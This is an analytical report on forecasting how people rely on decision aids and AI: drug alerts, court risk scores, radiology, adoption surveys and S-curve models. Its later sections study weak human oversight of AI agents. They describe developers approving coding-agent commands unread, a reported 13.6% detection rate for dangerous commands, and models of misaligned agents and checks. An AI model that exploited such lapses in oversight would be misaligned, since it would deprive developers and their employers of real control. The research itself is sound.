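Many of the alerts are wrong or irrelevant, so to estimate under-reliance we need to know how many of the overrides were mistakes. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* reports on a teaching hospital where doctors overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts about "very severe" interactions. Pharmacists reviewed some of the overrides and recommended a change in 3.2% of them. If the reviewed overrides were typical, about 2.8 of every 100 alerts were overrides that a pharmacist would have questioned, and doctors accepted 11.8. If all the accepted alerts were right, then:

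under-reliance = 2.8 / (2.8 + 11.8) = 19%

If only half of the accepted alerts were right, under-reliance would be 32%. Poly and colleagues include a study of kidney-dose alerts in which the override rate was lower, at 78.2%, but only 29.4% of the overrides were appropriate. The same calculation, again assuming that all the accepted alerts were right, gives an under-reliance of 72%. Under-reliance was therefore probably much worse in the system with the lower override rate.

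Doctors heed some kinds of alerts. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* reports that doctors overrode 37% of 2,361 alerts about patients whose genes affect how they break down certain painkillers. Emergency doctors overrode 4% of theirs, while family and internal medicine doctors overrode 52%. The override rate differed most by whether the patient had taken such a painkiller before. It was 60% for patients who had, and the published counts imply about 4% for those who hadn't. The overall rate stayed between 34% and 40% every year from 2020 to 2024, so a forecast of no change would have been fairly accurate.

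False alarms can also make doctors override alerts out of habit and miss the ones that matter. This may partly explain why the alerts have done so little measurable good. *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* (Holbrook, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found only eight suitable studies, covering 43,413 patients. The alerts modestly changed what doctors prescribed but didn't significantly reduce the interactions they targeted. The odds ratio was 0.86, with an interval from 0.56 to 1.34, which is consistent with a useful benefit or with none.

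### Risk scores in court

Some states require courts to calculate a score for how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing. Economists expected large gains from such scores. A 2018 simulation suggested that using an algorithm to decide who stays in jail before trial could cut crime by up to 24% without jailing more people. But it assumed that the algorithm would make the decisions, and in practice judges make them.

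Kentucky made pretrial scores mandatory in 2011. In the following months, the share of defendants released without posting bail rose by 13 percentage points, according to research by law professor Megan Stevenson, described in The Intercept (2020). By the start of 2016, more than half of that gain had disappeared. Stevenson said "judges were going back to their prior ways." A forecaster who assumed the early effect would last would have overestimated the 2016 effect by a factor of more than two.

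Advice also has an effect apart from the information in it. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky from 2011 to 2013, when the predictions that judges received stayed the same but the recommendations attached to them changed, and found that this changed the judges' decisions. A forecast of how people will use a score should therefore specify whether the score comes with a recommended action.

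Virginia began using risk scores in the early 2000s for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies. Offenders who scored below a cutoff were recommended for an alternative to jail or prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, measured judges' reliance on the scores by comparing offenders just below the cutoff with those just above it. The two groups are nearly the same, so a sudden difference in their sentences is probably due to the recommendation. Those just below were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison, and their sentences were about 23% shorter. Still, fewer than half of the people recommended for an alternative got one.

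Much of the judges' departure from the scores was deliberate. Youth is a strong predictor of reoffending, so young defendants got high scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. If the judges had followed every recommendation, young defendants' chance of incarceration would have risen by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants'. It rose by 4. Every departure would count as under-reliance only if the judges' sole aim was to predict reoffending.

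Judges also have reputations to protect. Many judges Stevenson and Doleac interviewed said that releasing someone who reoffends has worse consequences for a judge than locking up someone who would not have reoffended. A low score can give a judge political cover for leniency. But *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) points out that a score that misrepresents a defendant's risk can undermine the standing of the official who uses it.

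Judges in Virginia appeared to use risk scores less over time. In the published version of the study, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report no detectable gain in public safety and no reduction in incarceration. These averages can hide differences between judges, since *Judging Risk* found that judges vary widely in how they use risk scores and are divided in their attitudes to them. Results may also differ by place. According to an opinion piece in The Hill, pretrial detention fell dramatically in New Jersey with the help of risk scores but rose in Lucas County, Ohio, after the county adopted them.

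### Cockpits and cars

Doctors and judges mostly used decision aids less than the designers had hoped, while pilots and drivers have often relied on automation too much. The automation comes with the aircraft or the car, so a forecaster can use sales to predict how widely it will spread, but not how closely people will watch it.

A driver-assistance system may steer and brake correctly for hours while the driver remains responsible for taking over. To check it, the driver has to watch the road the whole time, even though nearly always nothing is wrong. The driver's own experience is also misleading, because a thousand miles without a serious error feels like proof that the system is safe but is statistically compatible with one serious error about every 350 miles. *Summary of "AI Safety and Automation Bias"*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, uses Tesla as its example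 of how harm can follow when drivers' beliefs about a system don't match what it can do.

Training helps, but it doesn't solve the problem. CSET compares Airbus and Boeing, which take different approaches to cockpit automation, and concludes that interface design affects even highly trained people. It also compares the US Army's Patriot missile system with the Navy's AEGIS, and finds that organisations can use the same technology differently because of their training and procedures. Two airlines or two hospitals with the same software may therefore need separate forecasts.

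These cases show that over-reliance happens, but they are poor evidence of how often. Investigators study accidents like the grounding of the Royal Majesty in detail, but nobody counts the times a pilot or driver noticed the error and corrected it, so the rate at which people catch such errors is unknown.

### Hinton's forecast about radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. The New Republic quotes him as saying it was "completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, though he added that it might take ten. Gans, an economist who was there, separates Hinton's prediction about capability from his advice. The advice also depended on a forecast of behaviour, namely that hospitals would respond to better software by employing fewer radiologists.

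Ten years later, the prediction about capability looks much better than the advice. Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology* describes tools that read some images as well as trained radiologists and sometimes better. But the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 17.3% from 2014 to 2023, according to the American College of Radiology. An economist quoted in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimates growth of about 10% over the last ten years. The average salary reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year, and one recruiting platform counted 7,469 open positions in May 2026. Training posts are at an all-time high, though the American College of Radiology's *When the Price of Labor and the Product Diverge* adds that the pool of applicants has softened. Britain is short of 2,300 radiologists.

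Radiologists have taken up AI, but estimates of how widely depend on what is counted. About 30% of US radiologists routinely used it in 2025, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists. Reality is far more complicated* (2026). In Britain, 75% of radiology departments used it that year, up from 69% in 2024, according to the Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR*. The British figure includes departments where only a few radiologists use AI for a single task, so it doesn't show that AI use is more common among radiologists in Britain than in the US. The British data suggest that AI isn't yet reducing radiologists' overall workloads.

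Someone who wanted to forecast employment from capability would have needed something like this:

hours needed = scans × reading time per scan + time on other work

Hinton's argument was about the time radiologists spend reading scans. But their caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, so reading time per scan would have had to fall by 20% to keep total reading time the same. Radiologists also consult other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician does the final read, so a US hospital that let software read scans alone would lose much of its income. It's also unclear who would be liable if the software missed a diagnosis. According to *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed* in The Decoder, Hinton has since said that he focused too narrowly on image analysis, and he now expects AI to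 make radiologists more efficient and accurate.

When he spoke, computer-aided detection (CAD) was already a good reference class. By 2016 nearly all US facilities with digital mammography used it, and radiologists still read the mammograms. CAD was much worse than deep learning, so a forecaster couldn't have used it to determine what the new software would do. But a forecaster who studied CAD would have known to look at the payment rules and to consider that hospitals might add AI to radiologists' work without replacing them.

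### Choosing a reference class

Five features of the situation seem to explain how earlier decision aids were used better than their technology or field does: who pays, who is liable for mistakes, how hard the output is to check, how soon users learn about errors, and whether use is compulsory. CAD and drug alerts, for example, are both medical software, but their histories are very different, so being medical software doesn't by itself make a past case a good guide to medical AI. The entries in this table are partly judgements, especially those on checking and feedback.

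| Case | Who pays | Who answers for errors | Cost of checking | Feedback on errors | Compulsory? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical formulas | No extra payment | Clinician | High, since outcomes take years | Slow | No | Little adoption |
| CAD | Insurers | Radiologist | Low for a marked area, high for the rest of the image | Slow | No | Fast adoption, no gain in accuracy in US practice |
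| Drug alerts | Hospitals, with federal help | Prescriber | Moderate | Rare, since most overrides do no visible harm | Seeing them, yes; following them, no | Doctors override most alerts |
| Court risk scores | Government | Judge | Very high, since nobody can check a prediction at the time | One-sided, since judges hear mainly about people they released | Scoring, often; following the score, no | Partial reliance that faded |
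| Cockpit and driver automation | Airlines and car buyers | Pilot or driver | Constant attention | Immediate, but serious errors are rare | Varies | Reliance beyond the system's limits |

A forecaster can use the table in five steps:

1. Decide which quantity to forecast. CAD is a good precedent for high adoption and a bad one for high acceptance, so the same case can point in different directions.
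2. Write down the five features of the new situation before looking at how the old cases turned out. Otherwise it's easy to pick the precedent that gives the answer one already had in mind.
3. Keep the cases that match on the features most relevant to the quantity. For adoption, these are usually payment and compulsion. For reliance and detection rates, they are usually liability, the cost of checking and feedback.
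4. Start with a range at least as wide as the spread of outcomes in the cases that are left. For drug alerts, that would mean override rates from about 46% to 96%, even though the pooled estimates are 80% and 90%.
5. Narrow the range using direct evidence about the new system, and give the old cases less weight as this evidence accumulates.

Drug alerts share nearly all of the following features with the prompts that ask a developer to approve each command before a coding agent runs it. The developer's employer pays for the agent, and she answers for the code. Approving takes a second, and checking takes much longer. Most approvals have no bad consequences, so she rarely gets feedback. She has to respond to each prompt but can do so without reading it.

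Doctors override most alerts, while Claude Code users approve more than nine in ten permission prompts, but both groups choose the response that lets them get on with their work. The precedent of medical alerts therefore suggests that developers will let most dangerous commands through, which fits the 13.6% detection rate that Anthropic measured. A forecaster couldn't have used the precedent to predict whether the rate would be 14% or 40%, because only a test with planted errors could show that.

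### Where the analogy with general-purpose AI is weak

Each of the older aids did one job, usually for one profession, and in most cases a hospital, court or airline decided to introduce it. A person can start using a chatbot without asking anyone, for work that nobody designed it for. Payment rules and mandates probably explain less about this kind of adoption than about the adoption of CAD, though they still matter for a hospital that wants to bill for an AI's work.

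Earlier decision aids also produced shorter outputs. A doctor can read a drug alert in a few seconds, while a developer may need an hour to check a long code change. CAD, drug alerts and risk scores left the final action to a person, so they offer almost no evidence about delegation. Cockpit automation and driver assistance are the closest precedents for AI agents because they act while a person watches, but they work within much narrower limits than an agent that can write programs and use the internet.

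CAD and drug alerts were also wrong so often that users learned to dismiss them. Current AI models are right much more often on many tasks, so boredom and inattention are a bigger concern than irritation with false alarms. Unlike a risk score, a language model can also explain and defend its answers, even wrong ones. Both differences suggest that people will reject AI output less often than doctors rejected the output of earlier aids. AI companies also replace their models every few months, so a reliance rate measured on one model may not hold for the next.

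The five cases are also a biased sample. Researchers study decision aids more when they disappoint or cause accidents, and spellcheckers and satellite navigation became ordinary with much less scrutiny. Even a random sample of five would be too small to support a precise probability. The cases are most useful for showing which facts to look up about a new system, such as a payment rule or how long an answer takes to check, and how wide the first forecast range should be.

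## Forecasting how many people will use AI, and for how much of their work

Direct data on AI use can narrow the wide range that earlier decision aids suggest, but surveys give different figures for how many people and firms use AI now. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports that published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. A forecaster therefore has to pick one measure before extending any trend.

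### Why adoption figures differ

The Census Bureau asks US firms whether they used AI in any business function in the past two weeks. The Real-Time Population Survey, which supplies the St. Louis Fed's figures on AI-assisted work hours, asks about 5,000 American adults each quarter whether they use generative AI (AI that produces text, images, audio or video) for their job. Yotzov's team, working mostly through central banks, showed a list of AI technologies to senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of those firms, 69% used at least one of the technologies.

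The figures vary greatly even within one country over three months. Allen and Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, give these for the United States between November 2025 and January 2026:

| What the figure counts | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used generative AI daily in the past week | Workers | 12% |
| Firms that use AI | Firms (Census) | 18% |
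| Firms that use AI, weighted by employees | Firms (Census) | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | Workers | 41% |
| Firms that use language models, weighted by employees | Executives | 54% |
| Firms that use any listed AI technology, weighted by employees | Executives | 78% |

Weighting firms by employment matters because most firms are tiny. Suppose nine firms have two employees each, a tenth has 182, and only the tenth uses AI. Then 10% of firms use AI, but 91% of employees work at a firm that does. About 57% of US firms have fewer than five employees, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employees account for more than half of all workers. Large firms are also more likely to use AI. By October 2026, 40.7% of firms with at least 250 employees used it, compared with 23.3% of those with one to four, according to Census figures in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*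 (Willison, 2026).

Allen thinks the surveys' results differ mainly because they sample different people and count different things. But weighting the Census answers by number of employees raises the figure only from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap with the executives' 78%.

Wording probably explains much of the rest of the gap. The executives' list includes robots, autonomous vehicles and machine learning for data processing, so a firm can count as a user even if nobody there uses a chatbot. Across the four countries, only 41% of firms use language models to generate text. Census respondents get one general question. Allen suggests they may take it to mean fairly serious use, and about one in ten answers "do not know". Executives may also feel pressure to say that their firms use AI.

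The firm surveys' headline figures don't measure how much a firm uses AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Two thirds of the executives used AI themselves, but average use across all the executives was about 1.5 hours a week.

*AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) reports that 55.9% of US businesses in the payments company Ramp's records paid for an AI product in September 2026. This figure leaves out businesses that use only free tools, and Ramp's customers aren't a random sample of firms.

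It's safer to compare figures within a single series than across several. British executives answered the same question twice within a year, and the share of firms using AI rose from 61% to 71%. The Census series rose from 17.3% of firms in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, according to Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. But that series may now have a break, because on 19 October the Census Bureau, following an executive order, began asking firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)". Forecasters who rely on this series should state in advance how to score their forecasts if the new wording changes the answers.

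### What chat logs can and can't show

AI companies also publish data from users' conversations, sorted by the work task each one seems to be about. These logs record behaviour directly, so they don't depend on people's memory or on their idea of what counts as AI. But they contain no information about people who don't use AI, so they can't give an adoption rate. They can't easily show which tasks have the highest adoption either, because a task's share of chats depends on three things:

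share of chats ∝ share of all work × adoption rate × chats needed each time

If fixing a bug takes ten messages and translating a letter takes one, bug-fixing will make up ten times as much of the log as translation, even if both tasks are equally common and have the same adoption rate.

Classifying the chats is also difficult. The St. Louis Fed study *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, by Bick, Blandin, Deming and Schumacher, compared logs from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft with the survey of workers. No two of the four sources had a correlation above 0.4. In the OpenAI data, 15.1% of messages were classified as editing written material, but the US government's occupational database lists that task only for jobs held by 2.4% of workers. Many other people edit text, but the database treats their editing as part of a larger task, such as writing a report or preparing a legal case. Without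 information about the user's job, a classifier can identify only the editing. Logs are therefore a poor basis for estimating how much each occupation uses AI, although researchers have used them for that.

### Measuring use task by task

Bick's team avoided this problem by starting from the worker's job. No survey can ask everyone about thousands of possible tasks, so the researchers used the same government database to find the ten most important tasks in each respondent's occupation. Respondents ticked the tasks they did, 4.7 on average, and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. For each task:

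adoption rate = workers who use AI for the task / workers who do the task

About 14,000 workers answered the survey in four rounds between August 2025 and May 2026. More than 80% of occupations had adoption rates above 20%, but only about one in six had a rate above 70%. Rates for individual tasks were lower. The highest was 61.3%, for reading documents to gather technical information, and fewer than 3% of tasks were above 50%. An occupation can have a very high adoption rate even if none of its tasks does, because workers use AI for different parts of the job. For example, 81% of computer programmers use AI at work.

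At the other end were 10 tasks for which nobody in the sample reported using AI, including driving trucks and collecting specimens from patients. In most occupations and tasks between these extremes, a minority of people use AI.

The survey covers only ten tasks per occupation, and its respondents come from a paid online panel, though the researchers weighted them to match official statistics. People may not notice AI built into other software, so true use is probably higher than reported. Task rankings were fairly stable from round to round, with correlations of about 0.75, which suggests the differences between tasks are mostly real.

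### How well exposure scores predict adoption

An exposure score rates how much AI could in principle help with an occupation or task. The system Eloundou and colleagues published in 2024 counts a task as exposed if a language model could at least double a worker's productivity on it. Such scores would predict who uses AI if adoption depended only on what AI can do.

The St. Louis Fed study tested six sets of scores against actual use. Across occupations, the scores explained between 5% and 53% of the variation in use, excluding a 2018 score for older kinds of machine learning, which explained 0.6%. The best was a 2021 score that compares the abilities a job requires with those AI has demonstrated. The three versions from Eloundou's team explained 5%, 40% and 50%, and those that assumed more capable AI did better. Across tasks, the same three explained 7%, 34% and 44%.

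A correlation of 0.73 between the best score and adoption is useful for ranking occupations. But the percentages describe how well a straight line fits adoption rates that the researchers already had. A forecaster with only the scores wouldn't have known where to draw that line, because an exposure score of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of workers will use AI.

The scores do much worse at predicting whether a particular person uses AI. A worker's exact occupation explains about 18% of the variation between workers, and the best exposure score explains less than 9%. The best version of Eloundou's score explains about 3% of the variation in whether a particular worker uses AI for a particular task.

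Some of the misses are very large, even after the researchers fitted the line to the data:

| Occupation | Adoption predicted from exposure | Actual adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Receptionists and information clerks | 54% | 8% |
| Medical secretaries | 61% | 17% |
| Customer service representatives | 61% | 30% |
| Chief executives | 52% | 80% |
| Construction equipment operators | 20% | 61% |

The figure for construction equipment operators is hard to believe. The study included occupations with as few as 20 respondents, so the figure for any single occupation could be far from the true value. The pattern among clerical jobs is more convincing because it appears in so many of them. Bick's team suggests that clerical workers often follow fixed procedures, handle confidential data and have little to gain from working faster. In occupations where AI use is higher than the scores predict, workers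 tend to have more freedom over how they work.

The study's economic model shows why better AI may raise adoption by a lot or a little. A worker uses AI for a task when the gain exceeds the cost, which includes learning to use the tool, checking its output and getting around any rules against it. So:

adoption rate = P(cost to the worker < gain from AI)

Suppose ten people write reports, and AI saves each of them ten minutes per report but also adds some work. The added work takes four of them less than ten minutes, so they use AI. It would take one of them 15 minutes, and the other five work under a confidentiality rule that forbids AI. A better model that saves 20 minutes raises adoption from 40% to 50%. Dropping the rule instead might raise it to 90% with the original model. A forecast based on capability alone includes the first change but misses the second, and it doesn't show how many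 people are close to switching.

Exposure scores are still useful where no adoption data exist, such as for a task that AI has only just become able to do. Even then, a forecaster should check the rules on data and liability and estimate adoption from similar tasks that surveys have measured.

### Why people doing the same work differ

The task a worker is doing explains only about 11% of the variation in whether the worker uses AI for it. Adding education, race, sex and age brings this to 13%, and also allowing each person their own general tendency to use AI brings it to 44%. Some people use AI for much of their job, while others with the same tasks hardly use it. This general tendency includes anything that affects all of a person's work, such as an employer that bans chatbots, so it isn't necessarily a personality trait.

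One explanation, from the St. Louis Fed study, is that people who learn to use AI for one thing find it easier to use for another. Among current users in the same occupation, those who had already been using AI six months earlier used it for 0.43 more tasks than newer users. This is weak evidence, because keen users probably start earlier and would have used AI for more tasks anyway.

A better test used differences in workers' mixes of tasks. Suppose two analysts both write budgets. The first also writes research reports, for which many people use AI, while the second also arranges deliveries, for which hardly anyone does. If experience with AI carries over from one task to another, the first analyst should be more likely to use it for budgets too. The researchers predicted each worker's AI use on their other tasks from other people's adoption rates on those tasks. They estimated that a 10-percentage-point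 rise in AI use on a worker's other tasks makes the worker 5 to 7 points more likely to use it on the task in question.

This approach removes some of the effect of personal enthusiasm. It still assumes that people who like AI are no more likely than others to hold jobs with many tasks suited to AI. The researchers controlled for broad occupational groups, but when they controlled for detailed occupations, too little variation remained for a reliable estimate.

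The same method suggested that using AI at work raises the chance of using it at home by about 50 percentage points. The standard error implies a 95% interval from about 25 to 76 points, so the effect is probably real but its size is very uncertain.

If experience spreads in this way, adoption will keep rising for a while even if models stop improving. Growth should then be faster where many people already use AI for part of their job than where nobody does. Training by employers might also increase AI use beyond the subject it covers.

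### S-curves and the ceiling problem

New technologies often spread slowly at first, then faster as more people see others using them, then slowly again as few non-users are left. The share of users plotted over time looks like a stretched letter S. The marketing researcher Frank Bass published a simple model of this process in 1969:

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

- F is the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted.
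- dF/dt is how fast that share is growing.
- p is the rate at which people who haven't adopted yet do so on their own, for example because they saw an advertisement.
- q measures imitation. It is multiplied by F because there is more to imitate when more people have adopted.
- 1 − F is the share of eventual adopters who are left.

Suppose p is 0.03 and q is 0.4 per year. At the start, people adopt at a rate of 3% of the eventual total per year. When half have adopted, the rate is (0.03 + 0.2) × 0.5, or 11.5%. When 90% have adopted, it falls to 3.9%, since few are left to adopt.

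F is a share of the people who will *ever* adopt, so the model needs a separate estimate of how many that will be. With p set to zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve, which makes this problem easy to see:

y = K / (1 + e^(−q(t − t₀)))

Here y is the share of all workers who use AI, K is the ceiling, and t₀ is the date when y reaches half of K. Rearranging the equation gives a straight line, ln(y / (K − y)) = q(t − t₀), so a forecaster who has chosen K needs only two data points to draw it.

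Weekly use of generative AI at work rose from 28.2% of employed adults in the third quarter of 2024 to 39.2% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog. With a ceiling of 50%, the calculation goes like this:

1. In 2024, ln(28.2 / 21.8) = 0.257.
2. In 2026, ln(39.2 / 10.8) = 1.289.
3. The rise is 1.032 over seven quarters, so q is 0.147 per quarter.
4. Sixteen quarters later, in the second quarter of 2030, the value is 1.289 + 16 × 0.147, or about 3.65.
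5. Converting back gives 50 × e^3.65 / (1 + e^3.65), or about 49%.

Other ceilings fit the same two points just as exactly, and give very different results for 2030:

| Ceiling | Q2 2027 | Q2 2028 | Q2 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 43% | 46% | 49% |
| 70% | 45% | 51% | 59% |
| 90% | 46% | 53% | 65% |

The forecasts for 2027 are so close that the survey might not show which is most accurate. Each round reaches roughly 3,500 workers, so a single result has a margin of error of at least 1.6 percentage points either way. A forecaster could predict 2027 correctly assuming a ceiling of either 50% or 90%, and so would learn very little about 2030 from a correct prediction.

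More data points don't solve the problem yet. *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work*, by Bick, Blandin and Deming, gives quarterly figures for any use at work. These dipped from 33.3% to 31.0% at the end of 2024, then rose to 45.2% by the second quarter of 2026. With a ceiling of 90%, a curve from the first of these points to the last reaches 70% by mid-2030, or 77% if it starts one quarter later. Adoption grew by 3.4, 2.7 and 1.8 points in the last three quarters. This slowdown could mean that adoption is nearing a ceiling, but sampling error could easily produce the same pattern.

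Evidence about the ceiling has to come from elsewhere. The task study gives some reason to expect a high ceiling, because most office tasks still have many non-users and experience seems to spread. Manual and personal care work gives reason to expect a lower one. The ceiling can also move. If a hospital gets a system that its lawyers will accept, people who would never have used AI become possible users. The Bass model also assumes that nobody gives up a technology after adopting it, but weekly use can fall.

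A forecaster with no strong view about the ceiling should give a range for weekly use in mid-2030 that is wider than 49% to 65%, because those figures leave out sampling error, changes in the survey question and the chance that adoption doesn't follow a logistic curve.

The number of users is only part of a forecast of how much work AI will assist:

share of work hours assisted = share of workers who use AI × share of users' hours assisted

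In the survey, AI assisted 4.1% of all work hours at the end of 2024 and 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026. Dividing these figures by the share of workers who used AI at all gives about 13% of users' hours at the first date and 14% at the second, if users work about as many hours as everyone else. Nearly all the growth therefore came from new users. Longer-standing users may still have increased their use, with newcomers' lighter use lowering the average.

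If 70% of workers used AI in 2030 and still got help with 14% of their hours, AI would assist with about 10% of all work hours. For that share to reach 18%, the LEAP experts' median forecast, AI would have to assist with about a quarter of those workers' hours.

### The dispute over pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think it will change society only as fast as people and organisations change, which is more slowly than the technology does. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials will still take years without reform. Narayanan and Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that use lags behind invention by decades in some fields, largely for safety reasons.

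The best historical evidence for their position is how American factories adopted electricity. They gained little productivity from it for around 40 years after the first power stations opened in the 1880s, as the economic historian Paul David described in 1990. Large gains came only when owners redesigned factories to suit electric motors.

The current data on AI look similar in some ways. Although 69% of firms in the four-country survey use AI, 89% of executives told Yotzov and colleagues that it had made no difference to productivity over the past three years, and more than 90% saw no effect on employment. In a far larger US Census Bureau sample from the winter of 2025–26, 95.7% of firms reported that AI hadn't changed their number of employees in the past six months (Tabarrok 2026, *AI and Employment*). The low adoption among medical secretaries and bank tellers also fits the idea that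 rules and procedures limit the use of AI where it could already help.

Kapoor and colleagues say many AI company CEOs hold the opposite view and expect superintelligence to remove such bottlenecks. A more modest version of this view doesn't assume superintelligence. Electric motors required a new factory layout, but a worker can start using a chatbot in minutes because it takes instructions in ordinary language. Bonney and colleagues found workers using AI in 23% of firms, while only 18% of firms had adopted it in a business function. An agent that can operate a firm's existing software might require even less reorganisation, because the firm wouldn't have to rebuild its systems around it.

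Revenue is the best evidence that use is growing faster than surveys of users suggest. The combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI grew almost fivefold in 2025, while the share of American workers using generative AI rose by about a third. New American users at work can't account for most of that growth, so the rest must have come from higher spending per customer, other countries and use outside work. But revenue doesn't measure how much work is done with AI, and a few software companies buying large amounts of computing could have produced much of the increase.

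Large organisations can also adopt AI quickly. Willison shows that among US firms with at least 250 employees, the share using AI rose from around 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October. Executives in the four-country survey expected the share of firms using AI to rise only from 69% to 75% within three years, although the British share had just risen ten points in less than a year.

Much of the disagreement comes from looking at different quantities. The number of people who use AI has grown quickly without organisations changing much, and workers can often start using it without their employer's help. The evidence that organisations set the pace is stronger for regulated work and for effects on productivity. It's less clear which side is right about the share of work hours that AI assists, because agents that can work for hours on their own are new.

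The share of users' hours that AI assists is a good figure to watch. If it rises well above 14% in the next year or two, mostly at firms that haven't changed how they work, firms need to reorganise less to use AI than Kapoor and colleagues expect. If it stays near 14% while models keep improving, their case becomes much stronger. The figure should also be split by occupation, since programmers could double their use while receptionists' use stays the same. A firm deciding whether to let an agent work for hours on its own must also decide how much freedom to give it, and the number of people who already use AI is a poor guide to that decision.

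## Forecasting how much freedom people will give AI agents

How much freedom people give an agent depends partly on whether checking its work is worth their time. They often bear only part of the loss when something goes wrong, so they may sensibly check much less than others would want. Product settings, habit and employers' rules also matter, and a change in settings can outweigh everything else.

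### When a check is worth its cost

A user gains from checking an agent's action when:

e × d × L > c

- e is the error rate, the probability that the action is harmful.
- d is the detection rate, the probability that she catches a harmful action if she checks.
- L is the loss that she herself would bear.
- c is the cost of checking, which is mostly her time.

Suppose a coding agent makes a harmful error once in 10,000 commands, a developer catches 90% of errors when she checks, and each uncaught error costs her $1,000. Checking a command takes 30 seconds, which costs $0.50 if her time is worth $60 an hour. Each check saves her an average of 0.0001 × 0.9 × $1,000, or $0.09, so it is rational for her to skip the checks. If the agent runs 25,000 commands a year, checking them all would cost her $12,500 and save her $2,250.

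Now suppose the same error would cost her employer and its customers a further $99,000. The check is then worth $9 to society, 18 times its cost, but still only $0.09 to her, so she skips it. A forecaster who puts the total loss into the formula will predict far more checking than she actually does.

Herley (2009) made a similar argument about computer security in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*. He argued that people who ignore advice about passwords and security warnings are being rational, because the effort of following it far outweighs the losses it prevents. There is also some evidence that people respond to the effort and losses in the formula. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes research in which people engaged more with an AI's output when checking took less effort, or when they were more aware of the consequences of an error.

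The formula leaves out the work of fixing an error. *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a worker can delegate a task and check the result, but has to redo the task if she catches a mistake. If redoing it takes $200 of the developer's time, catching a $1,000 error saves her only $800. In this model, delegating can also benefit the worker while harming her employer, because she saves effort and the employer gets worse work.

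*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models firms that can buy checks on their AI agents, such as hidden software tests. If all firms checked more, production and wages would rise, and each owner would gain less from checking than she had expected. Owners in the model therefore don't necessarily buy too little checking, although moving some money from extra AI capacity to checking would still make the agents work less towards the wrong goal.

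Users also have to guess the error rate. If the agent in the example really made a harmful error once in 1,000 commands, a check would be worth $0.90 and the developer should check. But she would have a 37% chance of seeing no errors in her first 1,000 commands, so she could easily conclude that the agent was safer than it was.

### Formal and real authority

A person can have the final say over an action without really deciding anything. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. If a manager has the right to overrule a subordinate's proposal but hasn't had time to study it, and their interests mostly align, her best choice is to approve it. The subordinate then has real authority over the decision. Overload and urgent deadlines give subordinates more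 real authority.

A developer who approves commands without reading them is in the same position as the manager. Her settings give her the final say, but the agent in effect determines what runs. A company can likewise require a person to approve every action and still leave nearly every decision to the agent, so a forecast of delegation should state whether it is about who has the final say or who in effect decides.

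Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, adapted this model to a worker and an AI that both look for a good option. The worker tries less hard when the AI is better, because her own effort is less likely to matter. In a simple version where the AI has the final say, an AI that finds a good option with probability E leads the worker to find one with probability 1 − E. If the worker and her employer want the same thing, the chance that at least one of the two finds a good option is:

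E + (1 − E)²

With no AI this is 100%, because the simple version assumes that a fully motivated worker always succeeds. With an AI that succeeds half the time it is 75%, and with one that succeeds 90% of the time it is 91%. The numbers depend on the model's assumptions, but they show how an employer could do worse with a mediocre AI than with none. In the model, workers try harder when they have the final say. Moving approval from people to software could therefore make people less attentive, though they have little attention to lose if they already approve nearly everything.

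### How users change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with agents that other companies built on its models. Users with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions turned on full auto-approval, which lets the agent act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%.

Users also interrupted the agent more as they gained experience. People with about ten sessions interrupted 5% of turns, and more experienced users interrupted about 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

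That explanation is plausible, but the interruption rate doesn't measure how often users detect problems. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% because the user already had enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

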